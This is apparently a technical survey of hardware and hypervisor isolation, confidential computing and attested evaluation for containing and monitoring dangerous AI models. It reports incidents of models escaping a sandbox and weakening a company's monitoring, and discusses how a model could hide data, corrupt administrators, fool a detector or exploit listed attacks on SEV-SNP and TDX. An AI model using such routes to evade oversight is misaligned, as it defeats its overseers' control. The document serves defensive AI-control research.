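For *Eliminating the Hypervisor Attack Surface for a More Secure Cloud*, Szefer, Keller and colleagues built a prototype in 2011 from the Xen hypervisor and a slightly modified Linux. They first counted how often the processor interrupts an ordinary guest to run Xen. This happened about 600 times a second in an idle guest, and 9.7 million times in the 75 seconds a guest took to start Linux. Each interruption gives an attacker an opportunity to exploit a bug in Xen, or in the emulator and host operating system that support it, which together have over 1.6 million lines of code.

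Linux can't start without some of this help, because it has to find out which devices and processor features are available. The prototype therefore runs a temporary hypervisor during startup. The cloud company supplies the guest's kernel, which saves this information for later use, and the prototype disables the hypervisor before any of the customer's code runs. The temporary hypervisor is still part of the trusted computing base, but the customer has no opportunity to attack it.

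Most benchmarks ran about 1% faster on the prototype than on Xen. The exception was a compiler benchmark, which Szefer and colleagues thought their changes to Linux might have slowed. No other guests were running, so these figures don't measure how guests on a full server would affect each other. In separate tests, a guest could slow a neighbour by about 1% by flooding it with interrupts, which processors of the time could not block. Guests also slowed each other through their shared connection to memory.

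The main drawback of NoHype is lost flexibility. The cloud company can't sell an eighth of a core or promise its customers more capacity than the server has, and a guest can't run its own hypervisor.

A running NoHype guest probably could not have used any of the four Linux flaws that allowed escapes in 2026. Three were in code that KVM runs on a guest's behalf, and PwnEscape was in host network code that a guest with its own virtual network card would bypass. But Keller and colleagues assume the cloud company is honest, so their design protects an evaluator from the model and from other customers, not from the machine's operator.

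### Core Slicing

NoHype relied on the processor's privilege levels to keep the cloud company's code in control of a core that also ran a guest, but researchers have since found many leaks between those levels. Core Slicing, by Zhou and colleagues, drops that reliance. It divides a server into slices, each with its own cores, memory and virtual devices. Once a guest has started, it has the highest privilege on its cores, and no code from the cloud company runs on them.

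Something else then has to confine the guest. Zhou and colleagues use filter registers, which determine the memory and devices a core can reach and the other cores it can interrupt. After trusted software locks these registers, nothing can change them until the core resets, and only a small trusted program called the slicevisor can reset it. A guest starts as follows:

1. A management program, which the guest doesn't have to trust, chooses cores, memory and devices for the new slice.
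2. The slicevisor, which runs on a separate core, checks that no other slice has any of them and resets the chosen cores.
3. Each core begins by running another trusted program, the sliceloader, which sets and locks the filter registers.
4. The sliceloader erases the slice's memory, loads the guest's operating system and starts it.

The slicevisor and sliceloader have 4,826 lines of code between them, slightly more than SeKVM's verified core. Neither has been formally verified yet, although Zhou and colleagues kept them small to make that feasible. They also do very little while a guest is running, so a hostile guest has few ways to attack them.

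Zhou and colleagues built two prototypes, and neither is a complete secure system. One ran on a board with RISC-V cores, an open processor design that already has suitable registers. Programs ran as fast in a slice as on the bare machine. However, the board could not reset one core at a time, so the secure version had to fix its slices at startup. The other prototype ran on ordinary Intel processors, had no security, and was built to compare slices with virtual machines under KVM. Compared with the bare machine, the virtual machines had 12% less throughput on a database workload and ran a graph analysis 10% slower, while slices avoided these losses.

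The new hardware would add little to a processor. When Zhou and colleagues added it to a small RISC-V core on a programmable chip, the extra registers needed 3% more of the chip's resources and the reset hardware 1.7%. They expect a smaller share on a server processor. A slice also needs unbroken stretches of memory, which can become scarce as guests come and go. In two months of records from a Microsoft cluster, a shortage of such stretches would have stopped fewer than 0.3% of virtual machines from starting, and none if each slice could have used three separate stretches.

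Separate cores prevent leaks through components inside a core, but slices can still affect each other through larger caches, the connection to memory and power use. On the RISC-V board, one benchmark took almost 50% longer when a neighbouring slice used the shared cache heavily. Dividing the cache between the slices reduced the slowdown to less than 5%.

An evaluator could put the model's sandbox in one slice and the harness in another. The sandbox's slice could run its own hypervisor directly on its cores, which would avoid the risks of nested virtualization. But x86 and Arm processors, which dominate the cloud, would need the new hardware first.

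Neither design would help an evaluator monitor the model. NoHype leaves no hypervisor running to inspect a guest's memory, and Core Slicing is designed to stop anyone outside a slice from reading that slice's memory.

### Guillotine's one-way separation

Guillotine also gives the model separate cores, but lets the supervising software see and control them. Mickens and colleagues divide a machine's processor cores into model cores, which run the model's code, and hypervisor cores, which run the supervising software. Each group has its own caches and main memory. Apart from one region that both sides use for requests, no wiring connects a model core to the hypervisor's memory. A software flaw alone would therefore not let the model read that memory directly.

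A hypervisor core can pause a model core and then read or change its registers and memory. It can run the model core one instruction at a time, make it stop when it reaches a chosen memory location, or switch it off. It can also clear the core's caches and similar structures, in case the model is hiding information there.

A hypervisor core also locks the model core's memory settings so that the model can't create new pages of executable code or change existing ones. Mickens and colleagues intend this to stop a model from adding code to improve itself. But the lock covers only instructions that the processor runs directly. If the model's software includes a Python interpreter, the model could still write a new Python program as ordinary data and have the interpreter run it.

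This arrangement would give a monitor excellent access to the model's memory, but the semantic gap would remain because the hypervisor is designed without assumptions about how the model's software arranges its data.

### A request for network access

Suppose that a model needs to download a software package for a coding task. Model cores can't operate a network card or any other device. They have to use ports, each of which gives access to one particular device and exists only if the hypervisor has granted it. The download works like this:

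1. The model's software writes its request in the shared region of memory and then writes to the port's address, which interrupts a hypervisor core. The hardware limits the rate of these interrupts so that the model can't overwhelm the hypervisor.
2. The hypervisor core examines the request and can log it for the misbehaviour detector. If the request is acceptable, the hypervisor core operates the network card itself.
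3. The hypervisor opens an encrypted connection and presents a certificate that identifies it as a Guillotine system, so that the other computer can treat it with suspicion. It refuses to connect to another Guillotine hypervisor, because dangerous models might use the connection to improve each other.
4. The package arrives on the hypervisor's side, where the detector can inspect it. The hypervisor core then copies it to the shared region and interrupts the model core.

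NoHype and Core Slicing let guests operate their own virtual network cards so that no hypervisor has to emulate the devices. Guillotine forbids this because its hypervisor could not then check each message. Guillotine's hypervisor makes the network connection itself, so it can read content that encryption would hide from a monitor elsewhere on the network.

The design guarantees that the hypervisor can check every request, but it doesn't guarantee that the check will catch an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's models reached the internet through a flaw in a server that relayed software downloads. A Guillotine system that allowed downloads from that server could have recorded the models' messages, but it would have stopped the attack only if its checks had flagged something in them.

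### Six levels and seven administrators

Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model can use its ports, subject to the usual checks |
| 2. Probation | The hypervisor restricts the model's inputs or outputs, or logs more of its activity |
| 3. Severed | The model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on for examination |
| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and the network and power cables disconnect |
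| 5. Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so that someone has to replace them |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines and the equipment around them |

The third level may be the most useful for an evaluator. It lets investigators send the model simulated replies and watch what it does, without giving it any contact with the outside world.

Seven administrators control the isolation level from a separate console. They need five votes to relax it and three to tighten it. The hypervisor can tighten it without a vote but can never relax it. The console and the hypervisor cores exchange regular heartbeat signals, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them or if the hypervisor fails one of its internal checks.

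Five colluding administrators can therefore relax the isolation. Blocking a vote to tighten it also takes five, because tightening needs only three of the seven votes. An absent administrator counts as a refusal, so three dishonest administrators can block the vote if two others are unreachable. But they can't stop the hypervisor or a missed heartbeat from tightening the isolation.

If a model had a 0.1 probability of corrupting each of the seven administrators, independently of the others, it would have about a one in 5,700 chance of corrupting at least five. The real risk is probably higher, because an argument that persuades one administrator may well persuade the rest.

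The chance of corrupting at least three administrators, enough to tighten the isolation without good reason, is about 0.026. Mickens and colleagues accept this imbalance because they want to favour safety. That is sensible for a shutdown that operators can reverse, but the rule as written also lets three administrators destroy a data centre. The two destructive levels should probably require more votes.

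### What the proposal leaves open

Guillotine is a proposal from a 2025 workshop. Mickens and colleagues report no chip, working software or measurements. NoHype's good results are weak evidence of Guillotine's speed, because NoHype avoids the checks that Guillotine adds to every use of a device.

Those checks matter most for the GPU. Guillotine treats it as a device, so the model has to send every GPU request through a hypervisor core. As a hypothetical example, suppose that producing one token takes 20 milliseconds and requires 300 GPU requests. If each check adds 5 microseconds, the token takes 1.5 milliseconds (7.5%) longer, and if each adds 50 microseconds, it takes 75% longer. The model's software could combine all the requests for a token into one, but the hypervisor might then have fewer opportunities to intervene between the model's layers.

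The hypervisor also has to operate the GPU, which the guest's driver often does on an ordinary machine, so some of that driver would probably have to move into the trusted computing base. Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor to be small enough to verify formally, but GPU drivers are large and complicated. The hypervisor must also interpret requests from a hostile model, so it faces the same risk from malformed data as an introspection monitor.

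The trusted computing base also includes the misbehaviour detector, whose design Mickens and colleagues leave almost entirely to others. They mention existing methods that could be used, such as filtering prompts and answers, or interrupting the model when its activations enter a problematic region. Separate cores would protect the detector from tampering but would not make it better at recognising misbehaviour, and a model that can fool the detector may not need to escape.

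Companies would have little commercial reason to pay for all this. Mickens and colleagues therefore want the law to require a system like Guillotine for the most dangerous models, with in-person inspections and reduced liability for companies that comply.

### Criticism and later work

Guillotine has attracted little detailed criticism. Schneier's *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (2025) summarises the idea without assessing it. The fullest response is *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* by Edera, which sells isolation software and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Edera likes the idea that a hypervisor built only for AI models could be much simpler than a general-purpose one, which is close to how it describes its own work. But it reasonably warns that the checks could slow access to the GPU, and that each new kind of model might need a different detector.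 Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run, but they don't estimate by how much.

Edera also compares the destructive measures to science fiction and questions whether the threat is realistic. Guillotine would lose little without the flooding and fire. Doubts about the threat are harder to defend now that OpenAI's models have broken out of a sandbox, although that incident was far less serious than the existential threats Mickens and colleagues have in mind.

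Edera's best objection is that a model can do harm without escaping. An agent with permission to change code or manage servers can misuse that permission, as OpenAI's agents did in October when they weakened the company's monitoring. Guillotine could record such actions if they passed through a port, but the detector would still have to recognise them as harmful.

Mickens and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly, and nobody seems to have published an implementation of Guillotine. *Governed MCP* (2026), a proposal for controlling how AI agents use tools, mistakenly describes Guillotine as running on existing processors, with special chips as a later step. Guillotine needs special chips from the start for its separate memories and one-way connections.

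Developers who want to protect a supervisor sooner must use existing hardware. *Airlock* (2026) uses a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts, to protect an AI agent's supervisor from the host's operating system and hypervisor.

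## Can encrypted memory remove the hypervisor from the trusted base?

A confidential virtual machine, such as the one Airlock uses for its supervisor, limits what a hypervisor can do to a guest. The hypervisor still starts the guest and gives it processor time, but the processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key the hypervisor never holds. An evaluator could then keep answer keys on a rented server even if the cloud company's hypervisor were hostile or full of flaws. The two main versions for servers are AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) and Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). Both are features of processors already on sale, whereas Core Slicing and Guillotine need new hardware.

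### A key for each guest and an owner for each page

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain AMD's design from the hardware up. Its central component is the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip as the main cores, with its own firmware. It works with the rest of the chip as follows:

1. When a guest starts, the Secure Processor generates a random key for it. Two guests that start from identical files get different keys, and no software on the main cores can read either key.
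2. The Secure Processor also computes a hash of the guest's initial memory, which it later signs for attestation.
3. While the guest runs, the chip's memory controller encrypts what the guest writes to main memory and decrypts what it reads back. Data in the chip's caches stays unencrypted, because encrypting it there would be too slow.
4. When the guest pauses and the hypervisor takes over the core, the processor encrypts the guest's registers too.

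A hypervisor that reads the guest's private memory gets only encrypted bytes. On newer chips, a setting called ciphertext hiding denies it even those.

Encryption alone doesn't stop tampering, because the hypervisor still controls the second-stage address tables. Suppose a harness keeps its running score in page 5 of its memory, which those tables map to page 30 of physical memory. The hypervisor could copy the encrypted contents of page 30 and restore them an hour later. It couldn't decrypt the page, but the harness would read an old score. Earlier versions of AMD's memory encryption had no defence against this.

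SEV-SNP adds an ownership table with an entry for each 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. Each entry records which guest owns the page, the address where that guest should find it, and whether the guest has accepted it. At 16 bytes per entry, the table for a server with a terabyte of memory takes up about 4 gigabytes, or 0.4% of that memory.

To give the harness its page, the hypervisor assigns physical page 30 to the guest as page 5, and the guest accepts it with an instruction that the hypervisor can't use on its behalf. After that, the processor blocks any attempt by the hypervisor to write to physical page 30. The hypervisor could point the guest's page 5 at physical page 31, but it would first have to assign that page to the guest, and every newly assigned page is marked as not yet accepted. The guest's next read of page 5 would therefore fail. Because the guest has already accepted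 a page at that address, the failure shows that the hypervisor has interfered, and the guest should stop. If it accepted the new page, the hypervisor could switch back and forth between the two.

The guest therefore reads back what it last wrote, or gets an error. TDX also keeps a guest in memory that the hypervisor can't read or alter. Asad and colleagues say the two designs differ mainly in naming and firmware details.

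### What the hypervisor still controls

The hypervisor decides when the guest runs, how much memory it gets and when interrupts reach it. It also provides the guest's disk and network connection and can stop the guest at any time. AMD doesn't promise availability, because no processor feature can guarantee it when someone else controls the machine's power.

A dishonest operator can still change an evaluation's result without touching a score. If the operator can guess from timing or network traffic which runs are failing, it can stop some of them before they finish. An evaluator who ignores unfinished runs will then overestimate the success rate. The operator could also starve the guest of processor time until tasks time out. An evaluator who uses a confidential virtual machine should therefore number every run in advance, keep the list elsewhere, and report the runs that never finished.

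The processor also doesn't protect data outside the guest's private memory, so the guest has to encrypt its own disk and network traffic. Disk encryption keeps the host from reading the logs, but the host may still be able to restore an older copy of the disk without the guest detecting it.

Encrypted memory also leaves side channels open. The hypervisor can observe when a guest pauses and for how long, and the two share parts of the processor. After researchers recovered parts of encryption keys from power readings, AMD said in a security notice that SEV-SNP has a setting to keep those readings from the hypervisor.

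The trusted computing base now consists mainly of AMD's chip, the Secure Processor's firmware, AMD's handling of its signing keys, and all the software inside the guest. It also includes whoever has physical custody of the server. Asad and colleagues point out that this is usually the company that runs the hypervisor, so the design treats the company's software as untrusted but still relies on its staff not to tamper with the running machine.

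### Extending the protection to GPUs

A confidential virtual machine would be of little use for a large model if the weights and activations were exposed once they left for the GPU. NVIDIA therefore extended the protection to its GPUs in 2023, starting with the Hopper generation. According to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), a GPU in confidential computing mode starts only authenticated firmware, encrypts its traffic with the CPU, and can prove its identity and firmware version through remote attestation.

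The GPU's driver runs inside the guest and encrypts data bound for the GPU before it passes through memory that the hypervisor can read. Commands also travel to the GPU over an encrypted channel, and the GPU releases the session keys only after the attestation checks succeed. On machines with several Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, the links between the GPUs are encrypted too. A remote evaluator has to check one report about the guest and another about the GPU.

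Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the system, found that NVIDIA leaves many technical details undefined. NVIDIA has published the source code of some parts, including a version of the driver's kernel modules, but most of the rest is inside the GPU or available only as compiled programs. An evaluator who relies on the system no longer has to trust the hypervisor, but must trust a large amount of NVIDIA code that few people outside the company can inspect.

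### The cost on Blackwell

The best measurements come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they are independent of NVIDIA but have an interest in the technology's success. They ran the same workloads on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with and without TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode.

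| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a model with standard, unmodified software | 1 | 34% to 39% less output |
| Serving a model with modified software | 1 | Usually under 1% |
| Serving a large model, well configured | 4 | 1.5% less output |
| The same model | 8 | About 3% less output |
| The same model, with answers of only 256 tokens | 8 | 14% less output |
| Training | 8 | 11% to 13% longer, or 24% longer with 8-bit numbers |

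The GPU still computes at almost full speed, and nearly all the slowdown comes from communication. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command sent to the GPU. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay. The delay from encrypted traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid, so training and short answers are still slower.

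The headline figure of a 1% to 3% loss in output is therefore fair for a company that has tuned its servers, but an evaluator who installs ordinary software may lose a third. The loss is also larger when answers are short, as they are in many evaluations.

A monitor that reads activations can fall behind the model if the server sends each vector separately. In the earlier example, a 60-layer model produces 1,000 tokens per second, and the server copies one vector per layer for each token. By Asad and Grunseid's figures, even a very small transfer takes about 30 microseconds, so sending the vectors separately would take almost two seconds for every second of output. Sending each token's 60 vectors together would take roughly a tenth of a second.

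Asad and Grunseid assumed the system was secure and measured only its performance overhead, on a single server. The overhead will probably be larger for models that run across several servers, because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card.

### Attacks from the host's own software

Researchers have broken these protections repeatedly, including several times in 2026. Some attacks require only control of the host's software, while others require physical access to the machine.

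| Attack | What it affects | Access needed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Interferes with a guest's running programs |
| Fabricked (2026) | SEV-SNP | Host software | Reads and changes a guest's memory, forges attestation |
| BadFuse (2026) | First processors with SEV-SNP | Host software and firmware | Forges attestation for any firmware version |
| Skyfall (2026) | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Reads a guest's data |
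| Mior (2026) | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor and startup firmware | Reads and changes a guest's memory, forges attestation |
| Battering RAM and WireTap (2025) | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Physical | Extract secrets from protected programs |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Physical, plus host software | Extracts secret keys, including Intel's attestation keys |

StackWarp shows that an attacker can harm a guest without reading its memory. The flaw affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, according to CISPA, the German research centre where it was found. The researchers told SecurityWeek that an attacker could use it to steal keys and passwords or gain lasting control of a guest. AMD rated the flaw low severity and has released mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes an attack by a malicious hypervisor. Most cloud customers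 don't expect to face one, but SEV-SNP is designed to protect against it, so an evaluator who uses SEV-SNP for that reason should take the flaw more seriously than the rating suggests.

Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April, is worse. Tom's Hardware reports that it gives a malicious host full access to a guest's memory, succeeds every time, and can forge the attestation report that the customer should have been able to use to detect it. The attack exploits a flaw in how the processor sets up its internal connections at startup, before the protection is fully in place.

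Attestation is supposed to limit the damage from such flaws, because a customer can refuse any machine with outdated firmware. This works only if outdated firmware can't sign as a newer version. AMD therefore derives each signing key by repeatedly hashing a secret in the chip, with fewer rounds for newer firmware. In a simplified version, firmware 12 receives the secret after 243 rounds and firmware 10 after 245. Firmware 12 can hash its value twice more to obtain firmware 10's value, but an attacker who controls firmware 10 can't undo two rounds of hashing to sign as firmware 12.

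The scheme depends on nobody obtaining the original secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it using only software from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. They call the final stage of the attack BadFuse. An attacker with the secret can sign a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released, so installing an update doesn't restore trust in that chip's reports. To carry out the attack, someone must be able to replace the server's firmware, which Shen and Qin say an attacker can do through the management controller. An evaluator's simplest response is to reject reports from Milan processors.

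The newest attacks, Mior and Skyfall, became public in November. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that AMD lists new firmware against Mior and new processor microcode against Skyfall, both dated August. Evaluators should require these versions but depend on the cloud company to install them.

A model confined to its own guest would have to take over the hypervisor before it could carry out any of these attacks. Confidential virtual machines are therefore a useful second barrier against flaws like Januscape. If a model escapes from an ordinary sandbox and takes over the host, but the harness is in a confidential virtual machine on that host, the model still needs another flaw to read the answer keys. The cloud company already controls the hypervisor, so the confidential virtual machine is the only barrier against it.

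### Attacks by somebody who can handle the machine

Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all use an interposer, a device that sits between a server's memory modules and their slots. The first two worked on older servers with DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail worked on servers with DDR5, the current type.

Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had passed Intel's checks as fully trusted and up to date. An attacker with such a key can sign a report that identifies any machine as a genuine TDX guest, even one with no protection.

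They then defeated the check on GPUs. NVIDIA's attestation shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but the software they tested did not reliably tie that GPU to the machine presenting the report. They could use a report from another computer's GPU and combine it with a forged TDX report. Their workloads, including a front end for a language model, passed both checks while running without protection. An operator who did this in an evaluation could read every prompt and change every answer.

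Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest processors. Ciphertext hiding didn't prevent this, because it restricts what the hypervisor can read through the memory controller, and their interposer reads the signals on their way to the memory.

No software update can correct the underlying weakness. If a guest writes the same data to the same address twice, current server processors produce the same encrypted bytes, and this repetition leaks information. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers varied the encryption at every write but covered only 512 megabytes. Intel dropped this variation to support a terabyte of memory on servers, and has indicated that it can't change the encryption with a microcode update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is currently unrealistic.

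The manufacturers don't regard this as a failure of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Asad and colleagues agree, and say the attacks confirm the decision to exclude them.

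This position is consistent and suits a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers or a rogue administrator, but not an evaluator who uses the technology to avoid trusting the data centre's owner. The owner has unlimited physical access and, if it also developed the model, a motive to use it. Asad and colleagues still describe these attacks as needing specialized equipment, which is hard to reconcile with a price below $1,000.

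### Where the machine is, and which machine it is

An attacker could use TEE.fail without physical access to the evaluator's server. They could buy another server, extract its Intel attestation key at home, and use that key to sign reports impersonating a protected machine anywhere. If the evaluator accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, the cloud company's physical security can't prevent this.

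Chuang and colleagues describe two defences that some users are already adopting. One is to verify that the machine is in a secure data centre. The other, which is stricter, is to accept reports only from listed processors in places known to be secure. Suppose an attacker has extracted the key of one processor out of a million. An evaluator who accepts reports from all million is exposed, because the attacker will use the extracted key. If the evaluator instead accepts only eight processors, chosen without the attacker's influence, the chance that the compromised one is among them is less than one in 100,000.

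Neither defence works against the owner of a listed processor, who can install an interposer in the machine. The evaluator would need a trustworthy person to guard or inspect it. A model under test doesn't have physical access unless it persuades or pays a person to help it.

### Encryption also shuts out an honest monitor

Memory encryption blocks an honest host that is trying to watch a dangerous model just as it blocks a dishonest host. Garfinkel and Rosenblum's method, in which the hypervisor reads the guest's memory from outside, does not work on a confidential virtual machine. A monitor on the network card also fails, because SEV-SNP checks the ownership table when a device reads memory and blocks access to a guest's private pages. NVIDIA's Argus therefore probably could not inspect such a guest.

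The host can still see how much processor time the guest uses, when it pauses, and how much data it sends and to which addresses. This may reveal that a model server is unusually busy or has contacted an unknown computer, but not what the model has written or which commands it has run.

An evaluator can often avoid the conflict between encryption and monitoring by encrypting only the harness's side. The harness, answer keys and logs go in a confidential virtual machine, where the host can't read them. The sandbox where the model runs commands goes in an ordinary one, where a hypervisor monitor can still inspect it. A compromised host could falsify the monitor's readings, but it couldn't rewrite readings that the harness had already stored in its encrypted memory.

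This doesn't work for the model server if the developer wants to keep the weights secret from the cloud company. The server then has to run in a confidential virtual machine, and anything that inspects its memory has to run inside too. The guest's kernel would again have control over an ordinary monitor program running there.

### An inspector with more rights than the guest's kernel

*00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) puts a monitor inside the guest and protects it from the guest's kernel. SEV-SNP can divide a guest into four privilege levels, 0 to 3. Software at level 0 can read all the guest's memory and decide which parts the other levels may use. The monitor, a small inspection agent, runs at level 0, and the guest's operating system runs at level 1. The kernel keeps almost all its usual powers, but it can't read or change the agent.

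An inspection works like this:

1. The owner of the guest connects to the agent from another computer. The hypervisor passes the messages along, but they are encrypted. The owner checks an attestation report, which shows that the expected agent is running and that it runs at level 0.
2. The owner asks the agent to pause the operating system. The agent asks the hypervisor to do this and then changes the system's saved registers so that the processor refuses to resume it. The hypervisor can't restart the system until the agent reverses the change.
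3. The agent reads the memory and registers that the owner requests. The owner's computer turns these bytes into a list of processes or open files, using a map of the kernel's data as in ordinary introspection.
4. The agent releases the operating system.

Schwarz and Rossow built a prototype and published its code. In tests of ten checks, remote inspections typically took 69 to 204 milliseconds, about 20% longer on average than ordinary hypervisor introspection on an unencrypted guest. The agent uses no processor time when nobody is inspecting the guest. The agent and the AMD software it builds on total about 13,300 lines of code, far fewer than a full kernel.

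The agent can also block a write to a chosen page and alert the owner before the write takes effect. This took about 0.76 milliseconds per write on a single machine, compared with 0.013 milliseconds for an ordinary hypervisor monitor. The delay makes blocking practical only for memory that should rarely change, such as the kernel's list of system functions.

The prototype detected all four rootkits in the test, but Schwarz and Rossow wrote checks for these rootkits, so the result is weak evidence that it would detect an unfamiliar one. The strong semantic gap also remains, because although pausing the kernel stops it from changing its records during an inspection, it may have falsified them beforehand.

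### Whom the agent requires one to trust

The guest's owner no longer has to trust the hypervisor with the guest's secrets or trust the guest's kernel to keep the monitor safe, but still has to trust AMD's processor and the agent's code. A flaw in the agent would be serious, because software at level 0 can read and change everything in the guest. Every attack on SEV-SNP described above might also work against 00SEVen.

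Schwarz and Rossow also assume that the host and the intruder inside the guest are not working together. The agent can't run until the hypervisor gives it processor time, so a dishonest host could briefly delay the agent and warn the intruder, who could then remove the evidence. A long delay would look suspicious, but a short one would be hard to tell from a slow network. Schwarz and Rossow suggest changes to AMD's hardware that would let the agent pause the operating system by itself.

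00SEVen assumes that the host and the guest's operating system do not cooperate, which is more reasonable for some evaluations than for others. A model that has taken over its guest's kernel and a cloud company with no interest in the result are unlikely to cooperate. If the model has also taken over the hypervisor, it controls both sides and can use them together. If a developer runs its model in its own data centre, the same company controls the host and the guest's operating system, which is the case 00SEVen excludes.

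Monitoring an AI model this way would raise two more problems. Schwarz and Rossow designed the agent to read a guest's main memory and processor registers, so, like a hypervisor monitor, it would miss most of a model's activations. The prototype is also specific to AMD and Linux. Schwarz and Rossow expect the same idea to work on TDX, which can divide a guest in a similar way, but they did not build that version.

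The design also assumes that the person who inspects the guest owns it. In an outside evaluation, the developer owns the guest and the evaluator wants to inspect it. An agent that can find a hidden process can also copy the model's weights, so the developer would have to approve the agent's code and would probably insist on limiting what it can send out. The evaluator would then need proof that the developer had started the approved agent, not a weaker version.

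## What does an attested evaluation prove?

An AI developer's own computers usually run an outside evaluator's tests, store the logs and answer the evaluator's queries, so the evaluator has to trust the developer about which model ran and whether the log contains every run. Remote attestation could replace part of that trust. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have built a small system in which the hardware signs a statement linking a score to a specific model and test.

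### Evaluators on the developer's machines

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these embedded evaluators can follow a model through training and talk directly to staff, but there are no standards yet for what information they should get.

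In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly.

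The programme OpenAI announced in November is narrower. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR may sample the run's transcripts, monitoring records and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). In October, METR had suggested that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI called its programme's scope "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

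Either arrangement lets an evaluator see more, but only through the developer's computers. If METR asks for 50 checkpoints, the developer's storage system delivers 50 files, and METR can't tell from the files alone whether they are the right ones. Earlier reviews had the same limit. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it worked from evidence that Anthropic had shared and conceded that its practices would not work against a developer who tried to game the review. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research also relied on internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks.

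Nothing suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI falsified any of this. A large deception would also be hard to hide from evaluators who interview staff and read internal documents, because many people would have to tell the same story. This protection is weaker at OpenAI. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics complain that the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages and need OpenAI's approval to talk to most employees. Interviews would also be unlikely to expose a small deception, such as leaving out a few runs.

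(OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research also uses the word "attestation", but for something else. There it means a formal statement in which OpenAI confirms what evaluators have heard from its employees. No hardware is involved.)

### Uploading a secret model and a secret test

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed for three parties who don't trust one another. The developer won't hand over the model's weights. The auditor won't show the developer the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. The user wants to know that the model answering their questions is the one that was tested.

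The test runs in an enclave, a virtual machine that hardware shields from the rest of the computer it runs on. Each enclave starts from a published software image that anyone can inspect. It receives the model and the test as follows:

1. The enclave generates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt it.
2. The hardware signs a statement containing the public key and the measurements of the software that the enclave loaded, much as in measured boot.
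3. The developer checks that the signature belongs to the hardware vendor and that the measurements match the published image. It then encrypts the model for that enclave and uploads it.
4. The auditor makes the same checks and uploads the encrypted test.

The host passes all these files along but can't read them. It also can't substitute its own public key, because the vendor's signature would not cover that key.

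### One score, from the upload to the user's check

Suppose the developer's full model has the hash 3a, and the test's program and questions together have the hash 7c. (Real hashes are much longer.) The auditor and a regulator have already agreed on the test.

The first stage, preparation, is optional. Enclaves often have too little memory for a full-size model, so the developer can upload model 3a to an enclave that quantizes it, storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters from 16 gigabytes to about 4. The enclave returns the smaller model, whose hash is 9f, and publishes a signed record that 9f came from 3a.

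The audit runs in a fresh enclave, which receives model 9f and test 7c. It runs the test, reduces the results to a single score, say 51.4%, and publishes a signed record that model 9f got this score on test 7c. Then it shuts down. A score with one decimal place has only about 1,000 possible values, so a dishonest test program could leak at most about 10 bits of the model through the score in each run. The drawback is that nobody outside can read the transcripts.

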